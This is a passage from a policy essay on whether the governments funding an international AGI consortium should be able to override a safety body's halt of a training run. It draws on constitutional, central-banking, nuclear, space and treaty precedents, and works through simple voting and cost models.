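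Halting a running model is also more disruptive from the first day, because people and agencies rely on it, perhaps for defence against cyberattacks, and some may need it back within hours. The same-day vote suggested earlier for security emergencies would make that possible. But it would also eliminate the waiting period, because in a race some government can always find that its security is at stake. A compromise would let such a finding shorten the wait, but not to less than the time the experts need for their first tests.

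An expiring halt works worst in this situation, because the system would come back into use on day 30 even if nobody yet understood what had gone wrong.

### Overrides that run out

Canada has had an expiring override for more than forty years. Section 33 of its Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the notwithstanding clause, lets the federal parliament or a provincial legislature declare that a law applies despite certain rights, including freedom of religion and freedom of expression. Each declaration expires after at most five years, but the legislature can enact it again (Department of Justice Canada, *Section 33*, 1999).

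Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau agreed to let the notwithstanding clause cover fundamental freedoms only on condition that every override would expire, according to Brosseau and Dodsworth's *The Notwithstanding Clause of the Charter* (2024). Some negotiators also wanted a threshold of 60% or more, but the final text requires only a simple majority. The five-year limit is meant to let voters respond at a general election before an override is renewed, according to The Canadian Press' *An explainer on the notwithstanding clause and how governments have used it* (2026). No legislature can use the clause to override the right to vote. Like Britain's rule on extending a parliament, this exclusion protects the elections that the rest of the arrangement depends on.

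Expiry has sometimes ended an override. Quebec attached an override to all its laws in protest against the constitutional settlement of 1982, then let it lapse. In 1988, the Supreme Court struck down the province's ban on commercial signs in languages other than French, and Quebec used an override to restore the ban for outdoor signs. Brosseau and Dodsworth report that when that override's five years ran out in 1993, the province lifted the ban on English signs and required only that French be predominant. But in 2024, Quebec renewed the override that shields its secularism law, which bars some public employees from wearing religious symbols at work.

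Overrides have also become more common. Legislatures have invoked the clause 26 times since 1982, 12 of them in 2018 or later. Public pressure led to the repeal of only one of the 12, an Ontario law against a strike by education workers. Premiers who used the clause have gone on to win re-election. About half of the bills since 2018 passed quickly and with little debate. Some scholars defend frequent use, arguing that the premiers who insisted on the clause wanted legislatures to have the last word on public policy. But the time limit has not kept overrides rare, which fits the earlier worry that a consortium's first override could make later ones easier.

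On November 27, 2026, six of the seven Supreme Court of Canada judges hearing the case held that Quebec had validly used its override power for its secularism law (court's summary of *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)*, 2026). A legislature may use this power before any court has ruled on a law, and it doesn't have to justify doing so. The judges also held, by four votes to three, that courts may still declare that a law violates the Charter while an override keeps it in force (CBA National Magazine, *Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s secularism law*, 2026). Only three judges found that this law violated religious freedom, free expression and equality, so the court made no such declaration. Lawyers quoted in *SCC’s Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses* (Mach, 2026) think the ruling could bring more challenges to overrides. A Saskatchewan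 case that depends largely on these declarations is due before the court in March 2027 (Hartery, *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, 2026).

A consortium shouldn't copy the permission to override in advance, because governments could then attach an override to a training run on the day they approved it, and the safety body would never have a veto. The charter should allow an override only after a particular halt, once the experts have said what worries them. The consortium should copy the court's other holding, so that while an override is in force, the safety body keeps its access to the model and its right to report that the run is still dangerous.

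Five years is far too long for a training run. Suppose instead that the nine states can override a halt for 30 days at a time, and that each override requires two thirds of the votes and the support of six states. The large state would then need five small states to join it every 30 days. Finishing a run with 180 days left would take the first override and five renewals. If each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that all five pass is 59%.

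The real figure would probably be higher, because a government that voted to resume one month has a reason to defend that choice the next. The states also lose more by stopping a run the closer it is to completion. But at each renewal, the governments also have another month of evidence from a more capable model. If the large state has only the five allies it needs, any one of them can end the override by changing its mind, or ask for something in return for staying.

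## Override with published reasons

A charter can let member states override a safety halt, provided that each government that votes to resume signs a public statement giving its reasons and accepting responsibility for what follows. This rule requires no extra votes or waiting period, so on its own it would let the large state in the nine-state example restart the run on day 0 with its 52%.

The statement could still protect a halt, because governments with no good answer to the experts might not want to sign it. If they did sign, voters, legislators and other member states would know whom to punish. If the run later went wrong, an inquiry would have a dated record of what each government knew.

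Votes and delays make overrides harder whether or not the experts are right. A duty to give reasons should deter governments more when their reasons are bad. In the earlier model, resuming was worth 6 to the states outside a race. Suppose the penalty for signing an override is 2 if they can show the halt rests on a faulty test, and 8 if they have no answer to the experts. They would override the mistaken halt and leave the sound one in place, provided readers can tell a good reason from a bad one. In a race, where resuming was worth 16, they would override both.

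### Canada's directive

In 1961, Canada's government thought its central bank was keeping credit too tight. It had no lawful way to overrule the bank, so it tried to remove the governor, James Coyne, who had criticised the government in speeches. Coyne refused to resign, and ministers then introduced a bill declaring his post vacant (Kronick, Ambler and Koeppl, 2025, *Don't Take It for Granted*). The House of Commons passed it, the Senate rejected it, and Coyne resigned anyway. *Revisiting the Coyne Affair* (Siklos, 2010) finds the case against him "not proven", although policy was excessively tight for a brief period.

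Coyne's successor, Louis Rasminsky, publicly stated his conditions for taking the job. Rasminsky (1961) wanted the bank to run monetary policy in normal times. If a serious conflict persisted after long efforts to resolve it, the government could formally instruct the bank and would then be directly responsible for the policy. A governor who couldn't carry out the instruction in good conscience would have a duty to resign.

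Canada's Parliament gave the finance minister the power to issue directives to the central bank in 1967. Under section 14 of the Government of Canada's *Bank of Canada Act* (1985), the minister must consult the bank's governor and get the cabinet's approval before issuing a written directive, which must be specific and apply for a stated period. The government must publish the directive at once and present it to Parliament within 15 days, or soon after Parliament next sits. Kronick and colleagues write that the government must also publish its rationale, but section 14 mentions only the directive, so a minister could apparently comply without giving reasons. A consortium could copy the limits on scope and duration, but it would have to add its own requirement to give reasons.

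No finance minister has ever issued a directive to the Bank of Canada, according to MNI's *BOC Needs Better Legal Protection Of Its Autonomy*. The prospect of the governor resigning probably deters ministers more than the publication requirement does. Past governors have signalled that they would resign if they received a directive, and such a resignation would alarm financial markets within minutes.

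Safety experts could threaten to resign too, but following through would be dangerous. If they all resigned on the day a run restarted, nobody independent would be watching the model. They would also have less reason to resign than central bankers, who have to carry out the policies they object to, while the experts would only have to keep monitoring work that others had restarted.

Kronick and colleagues propose that the minister put a directive to the House of Commons as a motion before issuing it. Opposition parties could then question the government, and markets could react, while the government still had time to back down. This order matters at least as much for a training run, because if governments publish their reasons only after restarting the run, even a strong rebuttal from the experts comes too late to prevent the override.

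### Australia's unused power

Australia's override also grew out of a fight with a central bank. During the Great Depression, the government wanted to finance public works, and the government-owned Commonwealth Bank refused to help, as The Conversation's *Governments have been able to overrule the Reserve Bank for 80 years* recounts. Section 11 of the Reserve Bank Act 1959 lets the government overrule the present central bank. AustLII's *Differences of opinion with Government on questions of policy* gives the procedure:

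1. The treasurer and the bank's board try to reach agreement.
2. If they fail, the board gives the treasurer a written statement on the dispute.
3. On the treasurer's recommendation, the government issues an order setting the policy.
4. The treasurer tells the board that the government accepts responsibility for it.
5. Within 15 sitting days, the treasurer puts the order, a statement by the government and the board's statement before both houses of Parliament.

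This is a better model for a consortium than the Canadian text because Parliament also gets the experts' case in their own words. A government can't easily dismiss an objection as vague when readers can see it. The timing is much worse, though, because Parliament sits for only part of the year and 15 sitting days can take months.

An official review in 2023 recommended abolishing the power, partly because no government had ever used it. The Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Views on the bill* records the argument that followed. Gordon de Brouwer, one of the reviewers, said that comparable countries gave their governments no such power, and that Parliament could still overrule the bank by passing a law. Richard Denniss, of the Australia Institute think tank, warned that without an open procedure, senior ministers might privately pressure board members.

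Ian Macfarlane, who ran the bank from 1996 to 2006, also wanted to keep section 11. In the Parliament of Australia's *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report*, he predicts that a government without it would rush through a worse law in a crisis. Peter Costello, who was treasurer for almost the same period, adds that the new law might leave out the duty to put both sides' positions before Parliament. Their argument applies to a consortium whose charter provides no override. Governments determined to restart a run would invent a procedure under pressure and would have little reason to make it demanding.

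The defenders of section 11 succeeded in keeping the government's power to override the bank. The treasurer, Jim Chalmers, had planned to give up the power, but by September 2024 he had decided to keep it and was accusing the bank of "smashing the economy" with its interest rates, according to *Chalmers is more in touch with the economy than the RBA* (Quiggin, 2024). That November, the Greens made keeping the power part of their deal to pass the wider reform, according to *Greens and Labor seal 11-hour deal to shake up central bank structure* (The Nightly, 2024). The *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) replaced the part of section 11 about keeping the government informed and left the override in force.

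Chalmers's criticism also shows that a reasons rule doesn't cover informal pressure. He could attack the bank's decisions without issuing an order or accepting responsibility for a different policy. Governments in a consortium could likewise complain about a halt until the experts lifted it themselves. This kind of pressure becomes more attractive as a charter makes formal overrides harder.

### Why "never used" proves little

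Macfarlane thought that section 11 deterred governments from overriding the bank. He told the senators that using it was too politically demanding for anything but extreme cases, and that senior people at the bank were very conscious of it. But that awareness could also have led the bank to avoid provoking the government. Desi Australia (2025) reports that governments considered using the power on some occasions, but that each time one side backed off or the two compromised, so the power was never used. The procedure protected the bank when the government backed off, but when the bank backed off, the threat of an override had changed its policy, much as in Lohmann's model.

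The 2024 dispute provides a little evidence that the bank can resist political pressure. It didn't cut interest rates until February 2025, months after Chalmers's attack, and he still didn't overrule it.

Serious disputes may also be too rare for the record to show much. Macfarlane expected the kind of conflict section 11 addresses only once or twice a century. Suppose such conflicts occur at random and the procedure deters nobody, so every conflict leads to an override. The chance of no overrides in the 65 years from 1959 to 2024 would still be about 52% at one conflict a century and 27% at two. Adding the 58 years that Canada went without a directive, from 1967 to 2025, lowers these figures to 29% and 9%. These lower figures are some evidence that something prevents overrides, but they don't show whether governments or central banks give way.

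A consortium could collect better evidence from the records suggested earlier, which the experts would write before consulting any government. If the experts regularly ordered shorter halts than they had first wanted, they were probably giving in to governments.

### Answering the nuclear safety board

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), one of Hastings-Woodhouse's models for an expert board, cannot halt work or impose penalties, but the US energy secretary must still answer it in writing. The board must publish its recommendations for comment and report to Congress each year on unresolved safety problems, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

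The secretary has 45 days to respond to a recommendation and may accept or reject it in whole or in part, according to DNFSB. The department must then give the board a plan for carrying out each recommendation the secretary accepts.

Between 2019 and early 2024, the board issued four recommendations. The department accepted three, at least in part, and rejected one. Four is too few for a meaningful acceptance rate, and the board may avoid making recommendations it expects the secretary to reject.

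A duty to give reasons doesn't guarantee that officials will give their real ones. The rejected recommendation concerned fires, explosions and other accidents at the Savannah River Site's tritium facilities, which handle a radioactive gas for nuclear weapons. *DOE Dismisses DNFSB Recommendation on Savannah River Tritium Safety* (Leone, 2019) reported the decision that September. The board later suspected that the department had an unstated reason. Most of the people at risk were the department's own employees and contractors, and the department may have thought that the board had no authority to make recommendations about their safety. According to *DOE Report to Congress Steers Clear of DNFSB Battle* (Leone, 2020), the department's report to Congress avoided the question.

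Officials may also answer without saying yes or no. ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Demands DOE Formally Accept or Reject Pantex Safety Recommendations* (2019) describes the board pressing for a clear decision about a nuclear weapons plant in Texas. In a consortium, the simplest protection would be to keep the run stopped by default until the governments' statement answers each of the experts' objections.

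Even when the secretary clearly accepts a recommendation, action may be slow. The board did not close the Texas recommendation until January 2025. The Department of Energy (2026) told Congress that work on another, from 2020, was still under way in late 2025. When a plan takes more than a year, the secretary must explain the delay to Congress, but that is probably less embarrassing than publicly rejecting a recommendation. Governments in a consortium could similarly avoid a formal override by saying they accepted a halt while describing further training as "testing".

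The duty to answer also depends on having a board that can make recommendations. In August 2025, the DNFSB had filled only two of its five seats, too few for a quorum, and one member's term was due to end that October. GAO warned that a single remaining member would have limited authority. If a government leaves a safety body's seats empty, it may never have to explain an override, because nobody will be there to order a halt.

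### When ministers sign readily

British ministers use their written override, unlike their Canadian and Australian counterparts. The most senior official in each ministry answers personally to Parliament for its spending. If that official thinks a plan is improper, outside the ministry's legal powers, unworkable or poor value for money, they must ask the minister for a written order to go ahead, known as a ministerial direction. A minister who gives one becomes responsible for the decision, and the ministry normally publishes the exchange of letters. This is fairly close to overriding a halt, because the official shouldn't release the money without the direction.

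Ministers gave few or no directions in most years of the early 2010s. The number rose in 2018 and 2019, when Britain was preparing to leave the European Union. In 2020, they gave well over a dozen, a record at the time, largely for pandemic spending. Officials couldn't show within days that emergency business loans or subsidised restaurant meals were good value. They warned of fraud and heavy losses on the loans, but ministers signed the directions anyway.

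Signing probably did them little political harm, since the spending was popular and obviously urgent. The same could easily happen in a race. Governments would cite the rival in their statements, and voters who feared the rival more than the model might reward them for signing. Governments would then benefit politically from the statement, and requiring one would do nothing to protect the halt.

Officials may also be comfortable passing on responsibility. An official who can object in a letter and receive an order in return has less reason to keep arguing. Safety experts might also accept an override more readily once governments had formally taken the blame, even though their job is to prevent a disaster.

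British directions have left a more useful record. In 1991, ministers overruled the aid ministry's senior official, who thought the Pergau dam in Malaysia was a bad use of British money. Parliament's auditors later revealed his objection, and in 1994 the High Court ruled the aid unlawful. In 2015, officials objected to a £3 million grant to Kids Company, a children's charity, and ministers directed them to pay it. The charity closed within weeks, and the members of Parliament who investigated could read the officials' warnings.

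Britain could easily absorb both losses, but after a catastrophe caused by AI, there might be no inquiry, or the inquiry might have nothing useful to recommend. A record is most useful for mistakes that the consortium survives, including the experts' own false alarms. If governments override three halts and each run proves harmless, their published reasons will help everyone see what the experts got wrong.

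### A shuttle launch against two objections

In June 2006, NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch the space shuttle Discovery although his head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, and his chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, had both voted "no-go". The mission, STS-121, was the second shuttle flight since the loss of Columbia in 2003. Insulating foam had broken off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and damaged its wing, and all seven astronauts died during the shuttle's return to Earth.

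O'Connor and Scolese feared that foam would again come off the tank, this time from the wedges that kept ice from forming on its brackets. They wanted NASA to redesign the wedges first, and they recorded their objection in the flight-readiness papers. Their votes didn't bind Griffin, so he wasn't overriding a halt in the strict sense, but he had to explain publicly why he was going ahead.

He gave two main reasons. The crew could inspect the shuttle in orbit and, if they found serious damage, wait on the International Space Station for another shuttle. He therefore saw the foam mainly as a threat to the spacecraft and the shuttle programme, a risk he was willing to accept. He also argued that a delay would leave less time to finish the station before the shuttles retired in 2010, and that later crews would fly under more schedule pressure.

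These reasons addressed the actual objection. O'Connor and Scolese still thought NASA should fix the wedges first, but they agreed the crew could return safely and did not appeal. Explaining the decision had narrowed the dispute to whether NASA should risk losing a spacecraft, which an administrator, rather than an engineer, should arguably decide.

Discovery launched on July 4 and landed safely 13 days later. The safe landing is weak evidence of who was right, because the shuttle would have come back 98% of the time even if the chance of losing it had been 1 in 50.

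A government that wanted to restart a halted run could reuse Griffin's second argument almost unchanged, by saying that a pause now would force the consortium to rush later. His first argument would be much harder to reuse, because it depended on the crew having somewhere to wait if the experts turned out to be right, and a consortium may have nothing comparable. The charter could require governments to explain in their published statement what they will do if the experts are right. If governments can't describe a workable fallback, readers will at least know that the override relies entirely on the experts being wrong.

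### Secret reasons

Governments will object that they can't publish their reasons for resuming AGI work. A statement that a rival is six months behind shows the rival how much the consortium's intelligence services know, and perhaps how they found out. An account of why the experts stopped a run could reveal a weakness that an attacker could use, or a capability that others would then try to reproduce. Even announcing the override might make the rival speed up.

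These are serious concerns, but governments can also use secrecy to hide a weak case. A charter would make that easy if it set no more conditions than the law behind the Gulf of Mexico oil exemption.

A charter could require governments to disclose an override while letting them keep the evidence behind it secret. They can name the states that voted to resume and give the general reason for the decision without revealing an intelligence source. American nuclear weapons plants already work under a version of this compromise. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board publishes weekly reports by its resident inspectors at five of the sites, according to GAO. Hastings-Woodhouse cites another precedent in the reports to Congress on the findings of the Defense Department's inspector general, which become public within 60 days, without material that would threaten national security.

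The remaining question is who should see the full reasons.

| Who sees the full reasons | Who could punish a weak override | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The whole world, at once | Voters, legislators, researchers and other states | The rival reads them too |
| All member states | States that opposed the override | Most readers may have voted for it |
| Legislatures in closed session | Legislators, mainly through budgets | They can't tell voters what they learned |
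| The whole world, after a fixed time | Voters, if the officials are still in public life | The run may be long finished |

All member states should see the full reasons before they vote, even if the large state has the best intelligence about the rival and would prefer to give its partners a summary. A government that signs a statement without seeing the evidence accepts responsibility for somebody else's judgement. If the large state won't show the evidence to the other eight, they shouldn't count it as a reason to resume.

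Member states are poorly placed to punish one another, however. If an override requires six of the nine states, at least six of the governments reading the statement have also signed it. Legislators are more independent. In a closed session, they can question ministers about the evidence and threaten to cut the consortium's funding, although a majority that supports its government may not want to.

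Every additional reader also makes a leak more likely. If each reader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the document, the chance of a leak is about 4% with five officials in each of the nine governments. Adding 20 legislators and aides in each country raises it to about 20%. Governments could reduce the damage from a leak by giving legislators the conclusions and the strength of the evidence but not the names of sources.

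Publication after a fixed time suits secrets that lose their value quickly. In the nine-state example, a statement about a six-month lead is probably harmless a year later, when the rival has either caught up or fallen further behind. Some officials would still be in office after a year, whereas the delay of 20 or 30 years that governments often apply to secret files would protect them until most had retired. The safety body should keep a sealed copy from the first day, so that governments can't rewrite their reasons once they know how the run turned out.

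The experts' statement will sometimes contain dangerous information. If they stopped a run because the model had worked out how to make a new pathogen, publishing their full objection would help anyone who wanted to make it. The experts would have to remove those details themselves, because governments editing the statement could also remove whatever made the override look reckless.

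## Whether funding states would accept an absolute veto

Voting thresholds, delays and published reasons all leave member states with the last word on a halt. An absolute veto gives the last word to the safety body. The obvious objection is that governments would never sign a charter that did this, and it rests on three premises:

1. A halt affects what states regard as vital to their security.
2. States seldom give up the last word on such matters.
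3. The strongest state can build AGI alone, so the terms have to suit it.

The first two premises give every state a reason to refuse. But a small state might sign anyway if joining is its only way to influence AGI. The argument therefore depends heavily on the third premise, which concerns the one state that doesn't need to join.

### Is a halt a security matter?

Forethought expects that governments that believed AGI was close would fear total disempowerment if another country built it first. Such a government would see each month of delay as weakening its defence. The US government already treats frontier models as a matter of defence. The Center for American Progress points out that an executive order on June 2, 2026 disclaimed any intention to create mandatory licensing for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued the order that led Anthropic to withdraw two of its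 models.

The best reply is that a halt can also protect national security. A model that escapes its supervisors endangers its host states at least as much as it endangers their rival. Halting the publication of a model's weights also keeps them from the rival, so defence ministries might well welcome it. Air forces let safety officers ground faulty aircraft, and few people consider this a surrender of national defence.

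But an air force can overrule its safety officers. Governments may likewise be willing to let experts halt a training run but refuse to be bound by the halt when they disagree with it, as the second premise implies.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its officials proposed in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report that an international organisation control the raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear work itself. According to OSTI's *International Control*, an official US history, the report left out enforcement because its writers didn't want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

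Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations on June 14, added an enforcement clause. Violators would face immediate and certain punishment, which no state could veto. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could normally block such a decision, but under Baruch's clause the other members could punish the Soviet Union over its objection.

Baruch's proposal would have left the decision with a majority of governments, rather than with experts as an absolute safety veto would. But it also carried a greater risk, because punishing a great power could mean war, while a safety halt only stops a project.

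Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning atomic weapons and insisted on keeping the veto. The Soviet side wanted the weapons abolished before any international authority existed. It argued that negotiations couldn't be fair while the United States could use its atomic monopoly to coerce everyone else, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts. On July 24, Gromyko rejected the American proposals as a whole and in their separate parts. In October, Baruch said the United States would refuse to sign any atomic agreement that included a veto, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past's *United States’ Stand*.

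On December 30, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and the plan was never adopted.

### How much the clause explains

The veto clause clearly mattered to the Soviets. Gromyko was ready to attack it within days, when he still had little to say about the rest of the plan. The sociologist Shils explains in *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission* (1948) that the veto reassured a government that usually faced a hostile majority in the Security Council. French, Dutch and Australian delegates tried to move the talks to technical questions, where agreement seemed more likely, but the Americans kept returning to the veto.

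But removing the clause would probably not have produced an agreement. In February 1947, Gromyko submitted twelve amendments. One deleted the ban on vetoes, and another implied that he accepted international management of nuclear plants. For nearly two weeks, an agreement seemed possible. Then, on March 5, he called international management "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". It was a central part of the plan and had nothing to do with the veto. The two sides also disagreed about inspections and timing. The Soviet Union wanted all bombs destroyed within ninety days, while the United States wanted controls in place before it gave up its own.

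Shils thought the Americans should have conceded the point because the clause gave them little. If a great power broke the agreement and refused to stop, the others would have to fight it or give in, whatever the voting rule. Canada's delegate, General McNaughton, had said much the same during the talks. Even so, Shils doubted a concession would have persuaded the Soviet Union to accept effective control.

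He also blamed Soviet leaders for treating the bomb as a fairly minor matter. Later evidence from the Soviet archives makes this hard to believe. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the UN talks closely. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. This is one participant's recollection, but it fits the crash programme. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), who likewise conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent.

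The veto clause was therefore probably enough to make the Soviet Union refuse, but the Soviets would have refused without it too. The episode strongly supports the first premise, because a state that was behind in a race wouldn't accept rules that kept it behind. It is weaker evidence for the second, because the Soviet Union would also have had to admit foreign managers and give up its weapons programme, whereas the founders of an AGI consortium would be allies who had chosen to build something together.

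In late 1946, the Soviet diplomat Gromyko made a concession on vetoes, agreeing that inspection bodies should work by their own rules and decide by majority "in appropriate cases". President Truman reported in February 1947, in a document held by the Truman Library, that the UN General Assembly had unanimously backed a system of inspection whose operations no state could veto. He implied that enforcement and some other principles remained unresolved. These statements may have been partly propaganda, and the system they described never existed. But they suggest that a state may give up its veto over routine operations long before it gives up its veto over enforcement. A safety halt falls somewhere between the two, because it concerns the running of a project but could decide who wins a race to AGI.

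### Inspections that a state can't refuse

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a better counterexample to the second premise. Any member can demand an inspection of a site in another member's territory, and that member has no right to refuse. The convention's executive council can cancel the inspection only if three quarters of all its members vote to within 12 hours. The United States, Russia and China all joined, so the strongest military powers have accepted a security rule that none of them can override alone.

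Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have lost little so far by giving up the right to refuse a challenge inspection, because no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. The law Congress passed in 1998 to put the convention into effect in the United States also allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The treaty gives him no such power, so using it would be a breach.

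A consortium should expect that a government might sign a charter with an absolute veto while its legislature authorises it to ignore a halt in an emergency. Members could demand to see each other's implementing laws before the charter takes effect, and refuse to start work if any of them contains such an exception.

### ITER and the French regulator

The governments that fund ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, can't overrule the people authorized to stop the work. The European Union pays about 45% of the construction cost, and the other members (China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States) pay about 9% each. These shares are close to those in the nine-state example.

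International organisations usually have wide immunity from local law. But in Article 14 of their 2006 agreement, ITER's members agreed that the project would follow French law on nuclear safety and licensing. France's nuclear safety authority, then called ASN, set hold points, which are steps the project may not take without the authority's consent. The members have no vote on that decision.

One hold point came before workers welded together the nine sectors of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will contain the hot fuel. Welding is very hard to undo. In January 2022, ASN declined to release the hold point. It wanted better evidence that the shielding would protect people from radiation and that the building's foundations could carry the weight. It also asked how ITER would handle sectors whose edges didn't match the design.

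Other assembly work continued. In May 2022, crews lowered the first module, a sector with its magnets and thermal shield, into the reactor pit. That November, ITER announced that the mismatched edges needed substantial repairs and that cooling pipes on the thermal shields had cracked. In 2023, crews lifted the module out again, which would have been far harder if they had already welded it to its neighbours.

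The members neither tried to overrule ASN nor threatened to move the project. Through the ITER Council, on which they all sit, they backed the repairs and asked for a new schedule. ITER also arranged with the regulator to make its safety case in stages rather than all at once. Crews lowered a repaired module into the pit in April 2025. The new schedule, presented in 2024, added about 5 billion euros to the cost and puts the start of research in 2034, whereas the old one had planned a first, much more limited test for 2025. Faulty parts and the pandemic caused much of the delay, so the halt itself cost the members far less than these figures suggest.

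ITER's members had several reasons to accept this arrangement that members of an AGI consortium would lack. Fusion power is decades away, no member's security depends on having it a year earlier, and no rival was six months behind. The objections were also easy to check, since engineers can measure a steel edge or calculate a load, but nobody can yet check a model's hidden aims this way.

ITER's members probably accepted the regulator's veto mainly because it was part of the host country's law. Any host would have applied its own nuclear rules, and several members had competed for the site. By accepting French regulation, the members agreed to follow an existing law that a trusted authority already applied to French power stations. They didn't have to create a body with power over governments. France could still change the law, so the veto was absolute only for the other members.

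If a consortium copied ITER, an American regulator could stop any run in the half of the computing capacity that Forethought's proposal puts on US soil. The regulator's decisions would bind the small states, but the American government could influence the regulator or change its powers. ITER suggests that guest states will accept a host's safety law, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the strongest state would accept a veto it doesn't control.

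### What Congress might hand to a regulator

The United States has no AI regulator comparable to ASN. As of December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to create one, none of which was law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| Proposal | What the regulator could do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Order emergency halts, block releases, limit how fast capabilities grow | Most measures start after 18 months |
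| MONITOR Act | Refuse the approval that an advanced model needs before release | Relies on outside organisations for verification |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Block dangerous models | Sets no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to granting the powers of a safety body. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could require companies to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as letting CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost at once. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs describes this power as targeted authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate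 danger".

All three proposals place the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire at will. Under July's version of the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would appoint an under secretary to hold the powers, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Trahan. A separate bill from that month would let the Department of Homeland Security, also a cabinet department, order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, as Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

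These bills show that American politicians, including at least one Republican, are willing to let officials stop a company's training run or release, but not that a president would let experts stop the government's own project. A president who disliked a halt could immediately fire the commerce secretary who ordered it.

A law like the SAFE AI Act could still help a consortium. If the charter had a clause like ITER's Article 14, the host's safety law would apply to every run in its territory, and a halt by the American regulator would bind the project regardless of how the nine states voted. Without that clause, lawyers might argue that an international organisation was immune. The small states would want their own regulators to have similar powers over the data centres they hosted. But each regulator could stop only the runs in its own country, and the large state could move a halted run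 home.

### Can the strongest state set the terms?

Forethought gives the United States a majority of the votes mainly because it thinks the plan would otherwise be infeasible. The United States leads in AI and, without a consortium, would probably dominate AGI through its companies or a national project. A majority also allows quick decisions. An absolute veto would remove much of the majority's intended benefit, because a few experts could stop a project that the United States largely pays for and could have built without them.

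The early history of Intelsat only partly supports this argument. The United States had the technology and money to build a satellite network alone. European governments considered threatening to build a rival, realised they couldn't, and negotiated the best deal they could get. Under the interim agreement of 1964, the American share of the votes started at about 60% and could never fall below 50.5%.

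Yet the United States accepted rules under which it couldn't decide alone. On fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5% of the votes. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if there was no agreement after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so if they sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. Most decisions were unanimous in practice. From 1973, a new agreement capped the American share at 40%.

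If the nine-state example used the same rule for overriding a halt, the large state would need three small allies at first and two after 60 days. Intelsat is therefore evidence that a dominant state will share control if it wants partners badly enough. The United States wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which it would have spoiled by imposing the system on other countries. But nobody at Intelsat could stop the work against the wishes of every member, and satellites never seemed likely to decide who would rule the world.

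It is also less certain that the strongest state can build AGI alone than it was for satellites. Forethought argues that the United States depends more on its allies this time, because they supply specialised chip-making machines, other parts of the semiconductor supply chain and talented researchers. Countries that formed a coalition before talking to Washington could threaten to withhold these things. Forethought thinks such threats might not need to be very credible, because its plan requires so little of the United States. That reasoning counts against an absolute veto, which would require much more. The allies' threats would have to be believable, and carrying them out would hurt the allies too.

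### What the smaller states want

A charter also has to attract the other eight governments. If the large state could restart any run alone, the others would be paying for a project whose safety rules didn't bind its most powerful member, and they might reasonably refuse to fund it.

The earlier cost model can illustrate the conflict with invented numbers. In a race, resuming a halted run is worth 16 to the large state. Suppose a more cautious small state puts the danger at 15%. It would lose 10 from a restart, because its expected damage is 30 and it would have lost 20 from the halt. Suppose also that there is a one-in-five chance of a halt that divides the two states this way. Apart from any such dispute, joining is worth 3 to the large state and 1.5 to the small one. Assume for now that neither state can leave.

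| Who can lift the halt | Large state's expected loss | Small state's expected loss | Who would join |
|---|---|---|---|
| The large state alone, at no cost | 0 | 2 | Only the large state |
| The large state with allies, at a cost of 8, if it finds them half the time | 2.4 | 1 | Both |
| Only the experts | 3.2 | 0 | Only the small state |

In this example, the states form a consortium only under the middle rule. But if joining were worth 4 to the large state rather than 3, it would also accept an absolute veto. Whether an absolute veto is feasible therefore depends on how much the strongest state needs its partners and how often it expects to disagree with the experts.

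Early on, the large state needs its partners most and knows least about which halts it will dislike, so an absolute veto is probably easiest to negotiate then. It is hardest to negotiate once a training run is going well and a rival has appeared. Governments that don't yet believe in AGI might agree to a veto with little thought, but they might also see no reason to set up a consortium.

The result changes if the large state can leave. With the earlier exit cost of 14, it would leave rather than lose 16, so its expected loss from an absolute veto is 2.8. It signs because it gains 3 by joining. The small state foresees that the run will restart anyway, expects to lose 2, and stays out. The middle rule now fails too, because the large state leaves whenever it can't find allies. A large state that readily accepts an absolute veto may not expect to obey it, and its partners would be right to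 ask how much it would lose by leaving.

### Escape clauses

Political scientists have studied a similar bargain in trade agreements, where an escape clause lets a state temporarily suspend its obligations without leaving the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) explains why governments might want such a clause and why using it should carry a penalty.

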